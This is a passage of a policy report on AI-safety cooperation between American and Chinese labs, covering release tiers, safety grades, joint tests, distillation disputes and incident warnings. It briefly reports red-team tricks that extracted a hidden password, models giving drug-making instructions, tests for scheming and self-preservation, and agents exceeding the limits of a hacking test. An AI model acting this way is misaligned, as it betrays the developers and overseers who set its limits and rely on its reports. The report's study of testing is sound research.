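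To assign a tier, DeepSeek needs to know how capable the leading American models are. Its access to those models is limited, so it may have to rely partly on the test results that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. The care DeepSeek takes with its next model could then depend on whether American labs report honestly on their own. Published results would be more useful for this purpose if both sides used the same tests.

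When DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, outside researchers will be able to check some of the company's conduct. They can compare the model with the strongest ones available and work out which tier it belonged in. They will not see the recorded safety margin or the committee's reasons. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management, legal, product and other teams, and they invite outside experts when they think it necessary.

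### How far practice matches the promises

The *AI Safety Index* is the most recent independent scoring that includes Chinese companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they each knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The panel included Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng, its only member based in China.

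| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D− | D− | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | F | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | D− | D− | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D | D | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | C− | C− | D− |

The gap in grades is widest where they depend on what companies have published about their own testing. It is much narrower for current harms, where grades rely partly on outside tests of how the models behave, and where Z.ai and Alibaba score close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind and ahead of Meta. Their models may therefore be safer in ordinary use than their limited disclosures suggest, though these tests provide little evidence about catastrophic risks. Nationality also explains less than the table suggests, since two Western companies, xAI and Mistral,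 failed too.

The index measures the Western kind of openness better than the Chinese kind. Companies get no credit specifically for publishing weights, although one indicator, on support for outside research, includes access to models. Another covers whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is nearly impossible once the weights are public. The grade for information sharing also depends on whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Moonshot is not in the index, and DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks predates the company's new policy.

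Companies with highly graded safety documents may not keep to them. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached red lines, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it. DeepSeek's tiers also depend on competitors. Companies on both sides therefore have a practical reason to compare test results, since their caution depends on what others do.

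Delaying a model's training is better evidence of caution than publishing a safety framework, because a delay sets the company back. 刘 reports that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Outsiders can't verify either delay, and both companies may have had other reasons as well. If safety problems did cause the delays, a shared safety method would shorten delays like these, as the race models predict.

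## Tests, warnings and accusations between companies

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. In 2026 they negotiated a more formal exchange, but it fell through. Both companies are based in San Francisco, so distrust between countries cannot explain the failure.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models that would have interfered with the tests.

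OpenAI (2025) describes a set of tests of whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's. The testers hid a password in the developer's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it, for instance by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Both Claude models and o3 resisted every attempt in this set. The models did almost as well on a harder set, but in one case Opus 4 recognized the trick and still quoted the password while explaining that it should return nothing.

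Claude resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, less well than o3 and o4-mini did. On hard factual questions, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a goal of its own. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best on these tests, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

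Anthropic tested models for flattery, sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It found none seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI warned against using the results to rank the models. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that people had found made particular OpenAI models disobey, so Claude's good score may only mean that it had different weaknesses. In another test, Claude's lower score rose to o3's level once OpenAI accounted for mistakes by the automatic grader. A Chinese and an American lab that exchanged only scores could easily miss problems like these.

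In the exchange, neither company handed over weights or unreleased models, and OpenAI wrote that the tests were fairly simple to run. In a similar exchange with DeepSeek, OpenAI could run its tests even more easily, because it can download DeepSeek's models. For DeepSeek to test OpenAI's models, OpenAI would have to let it query them with some of the filters off.

### The agreement that fell through

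The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* made the second plan public. OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for weaknesses and dangers. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and neither would keep the other's data.

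OpenAI and Anthropic drew up contracts to test each other's AI, then dropped the plan "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests they dropped it because testing shows a rival where a model breaks and gives the rival answers to train its own model on. This explanation fits the terms poorly, because each company could already buy access to the models to be tested, and the agreement would have stopped it from keeping the answers.

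Ehsan's other explanation, liability, is more plausible. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing that a model was dangerous and OpenAI kept selling it, anyone the model later harmed could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who has suggested a similar testing scheme, said the liability "would be enormous". But both companies published their criticisms of each other in 2025. Perhaps the lawyers found a binding contract riskier than a one-time experiment.

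Competition law may also have played a part. Lawfare argued in March 2026 that just the fear of regulators acting can deter cautious companies from working together on safety, and suggested that it may also keep unreleased models out of joint tests. The International Center for Law & Economics cites both points. Leaving out unreleased models seriously limits joint tests, because a test can prevent the most harm before a model is released.

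These obstacles arise whether or not a Chinese lab is involved. An American and a Chinese lab would also face export rules and political suspicion.

Western labs have found it easier to work together against a common opponent. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information on Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They used the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Sharing this information helps each company protect its own revenue, while reporting a flaw in a rival's model mostly helps the rival.

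### Contacts between Chinese and Western companies

Much of the testing between Chinese and Western companies is one-sided, like DeepSeek's comparison of its own safeguards with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that a DeepSeek model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's test of whether models give out rare information about biological weapons. He did not name the model or describe the test in detail, so DeepSeek could not have used the remark to fix the problem.

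A company that wants another company to fix a dangerous flaw will usually report the flaw privately first, so Chinese and Western labs may have exchanged warnings that outsiders don't know about.

An older way for Western companies to do research with people in China is to employ them, as Microsoft does at Microsoft Research Asia. As relations between the US and Chinese governments worsened, Microsoft limited its Beijing laboratory's work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media, and barred it from hiring students from universities tied to the Chinese military, the New York Times reported in January 2024. Researchers at a new branch in Vancouver had free access to OpenAI's systems. Microsoft kept the Beijing laboratory but opened further branches in Tokyo in 2024 and Singapore in 2025.

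Microsoft came to treat its researchers in Beijing differently from those in Vancouver, even though they were colleagues who did not compete for customers. Between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are in the same country, the obstacle was competition. Being in different countries or competing is enough to limit cooperation, and a Chinese and an American lab face both obstacles.

### How distillation works

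In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Suppose a company wants a model that repairs software. It sends a stronger model 500,000 programming problems, keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check, and trains its own model to reproduce them. For a problem *x* and a solution made up of the words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the training makes this sum as small as possible:

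−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next word. The sum is large when the student gives low probabilities to the teacher's words, so as the sum shrinks, the student's answers become more like the teacher's.

A company that owns the teacher model can learn more from each answer, because it also sees the probabilities of all the words the teacher did not choose. An outsider usually sees only the text, and often not the reasoning behind it. The teacher can also score the student model's repeated attempts at a problem, and the developer then trains the student to produce more answers like the ones that scored well.

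Labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model when its terms of service forbid it.

### The accusations and the evidence

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, and repeated the accusation to a committee of the House of Representatives in February 2026. That month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

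The White House also accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, as quoted in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Schiff. In June 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help create Kimi K3, according to *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Three US agencies made their accusation against six Chinese firms in September.

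Anthropic's figures are the most specific public evidence for its February charges. The company said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and information from partners, and that some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's logs. The charge about Fable and K3 is harder to assess, because settling it would also require Moonshot's training data, which isn't public.

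If Anthropic's counts are right, they are large enough to matter. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it showed that about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, could make much smaller models far better at reasoning. Anthropic attributed more than four times that many exchanges to Moonshot, and less than a fifth of that number to DeepSeek. But a count of exchanges does not show how many a company used for training, or how much of a later model's ability came from them. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on distilled answers, most of the model's ability could still come from Moonshot's own work.

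The Chinese government has called the charges groundless. DeepSeek says it picked up OpenAI's answers unintentionally from web pages, which is plausible because the web is full of such text. For the same reason, a Chinese model calling itself ChatGPT or Claude is weak evidence of deliberate copying. But DeepSeek's explanation would not explain thousands of fraudulent accounts, if these existed. It is also unsettled whether distillation is legally theft. Distillation can break a contract, but American copyright protects only work by human authors, so it is hard for a lab to claim a model's answers as its property.

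Open weights make a better test possible. A model can watermark its text by slightly favoring certain words. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta showed that another model trained on that text picks up traces that a statistical test can find. If Anthropic had watermarked Fable's answers, it could give the watermark key to a neutral laboratory, which could look for the traces in K3's public weights. The laboratory would not need Anthropic's customer logs or Moonshot's training data.

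Supporters of action against distillation also present the practice as a safety problem. Schiff's office cites experts who warn that distillation will let foreign models endanger national security and public safety. A model trained only on another model's programming answers may well learn to find software flaws without learning when to refuse. But its developer can add safeguards or remove abilities, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro. The risk therefore depends mostly on what the developer does after distillation, and an American lab could help with that if the two companies were talking to each other.

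The dispute has made American politicians more eager to protect American models. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to have NIST, the federal standards agency, help companies counter foreign distillation. An American lab that gave a Chinese competitor special access for safety tests would now have to justify that access to Congress.

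### Who may use the American models

OpenAI began blocking API access from mainland China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries where it doesn't offer its services. The rule applies wherever the company operates, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore can't use Claude. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data with the authorities, and that they could distill its models to build competing ones.

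These limits also keep out people who want to test the models for safety. A Chinese developer can't openly check whether its method for detecting deception works on Claude. DeepSeek faces the same problem when it compares its models with closed ones under its new release policy. Some users in China reach American models through resellers, but a reseller may secretly substitute a cheaper model, which would invalidate the test results.

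Even a safety tester who has access to a model can look like a distiller. Both send thousands of similar questions, often on sensitive subjects, and ask the model to explain its reasoning. As a company gets better at blocking distillation, it will probably block more harmless testers too. It can make exceptions for testers it knows, but most of those are Western.

The abandoned agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests a way around this. A Chinese tester could use a released model through a monitored account, ask no more than an agreed number of questions, and promise not to keep the answers. Since an American lab might not believe the promise, a third party, perhaps in Singapore, could run the questions and return only the scores and a few examples. A few thousand questions would be enough for many safety tests but of little use for distillation.

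### Proposals for labs to warn each other

In September 2026 the US government considered bringing companies into its talks with China. One of Reuters' sources said Washington had suggested asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a similar report by Nikkei. The arrangement the two presidents endorsed later that month provides only for a channel between governments.

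One advantage of the idea is that an engineer at one lab could warn an engineer at another without waiting for two ministries. But labs that police themselves decide what to report, and OpenAI and DeepSeek each have reasons to keep quiet if one of their models escapes in an embarrassing way. The US also planned to raise distillation in the same talks, so it would be asking Chinese labs to share sensitive information with the companies that accuse them of theft.

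On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call could still be useful if the signatory companies develop a standard form for alerts, because a Chinese lab could use the form without joining an agreement.

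### What a useful warning would contain

The table shows what an American lab would have to tell Chinese labs if it found that one of its agents had escaped from a test through a flaw in a free software tool that the Chinese labs also use.

| Content of the warning | Use to the other lab | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The tool, its version and the flaw | Shows whether the lab is exposed | Which software the sender uses, and a way to attack others |
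| The agent's task and the limits on it | Shows whether the agent disobeyed or misunderstood | Something of how the sender tests |
| What the agent did, in order | Helps the lab find the same behavior in its own records | That the sender has an agent able to do this |
| How often it happened | Shows how urgent the problem is | How reliable the agent is |
| A temporary fix | Stops further escapes | Part of the sender's defenses |
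| A contact, and who may see the warning | Allows questions | Very little |

A company sending a warning can leave out the model's name, its size, how it was trained and when it will go on sale. It can also round "31 of 400 runs" to "fewer than one run in ten". The model's ability is the hardest thing to hide, and according to the models of an AI race, news of that ability could make a rival more careful or encourage it to catch up.

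A real warning from 2026 had several of these parts. On August 3 the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test that began on July 25. The agents were supposed to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden marker, and their instructions named several systems as out of bounds. The institute identified 19 events, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another lab's models. OpenAI needed the instructions to judge whether its model had broken a rule or had never received one.

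The institute is not a competitor, so OpenAI had less reason to suspect its motives. OpenAI's account also does not name the other lab. An intermediary could likewise pass on a warning from an American lab to Chinese ones without naming the sender, though the recipients might guess because there are so few labs at the frontier.

Chinese law makes it harder to share information about security flaws that haven't been fixed. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid giving information about unpublished flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. A Chinese lab that found a flaw in an American company's tool could therefore tell that company but not another American company, such as OpenAI. An American lab that told DeepSeek about a flaw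 in DeepSeek's software would have to assume that the Chinese government would soon know of it, and might worry that Chinese spies would exploit it elsewhere.

American export controls on hacking technology exempt flaw reports and incident response, but sharing information with a Chinese company on the Entity List, such as Z.ai, may still be prohibited unless the information is public. In the example, the American lab would do best to tell the tool's makers first, wait for them to fix it, and then publish the warning. This avoids most of the legal problems but leaves other labs exposed in the meantime. It doesn't work for a jailbreak that also defeats open-weight models, since nobody can fix the copies already in use.

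### When a warning becomes an agreement

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The EU's main competition rule and China's Anti-Monopoly Law also explicitly name restrictions on technical development. A lab that only reports what its agent did makes no agreement, so the legal risk should be small. The risk grows if the labs also discuss prices, release dates or computing capacity, or if both promise to hold back their next models until they have solved the problem.

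In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing the most advanced AI development and wrote that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). That same week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down.

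*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) says that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint cites Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from discussing cooperation in public.

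Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Companies could use the exemption as a defense in court, but they could still be sued. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and courts could halt conduct that harmed competition, according to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. A Chinese lab would be unlikely to welcome having its security problems disclosed to the US government under a law written partly to protect American companies from Chinese ones.

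The senators got an exemption into the annual defense bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but in mid-September any AI proposal looked unlikely to pass that year. The Trump administration has since dismissed as "moat-digging" the labs' request for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). It is reasonable to suspect the labs of protecting their position, because established companies gain if everyone slows down while they are ahead. That suspicion does not apply to a warning about a software flaw, because the warning helps small developers as much as large ones.

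Regulators could remove much of the doubt about competition law without a new law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate competition law. ProMarket reports that in February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidance for cooperation between competitors. They could use that guidance to give the same assurance for warnings about AI. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned exchange. An American lab could do this before it has anything to report, by sending the department a blank warning form and a list of proposed recipients, including Chinese ones.
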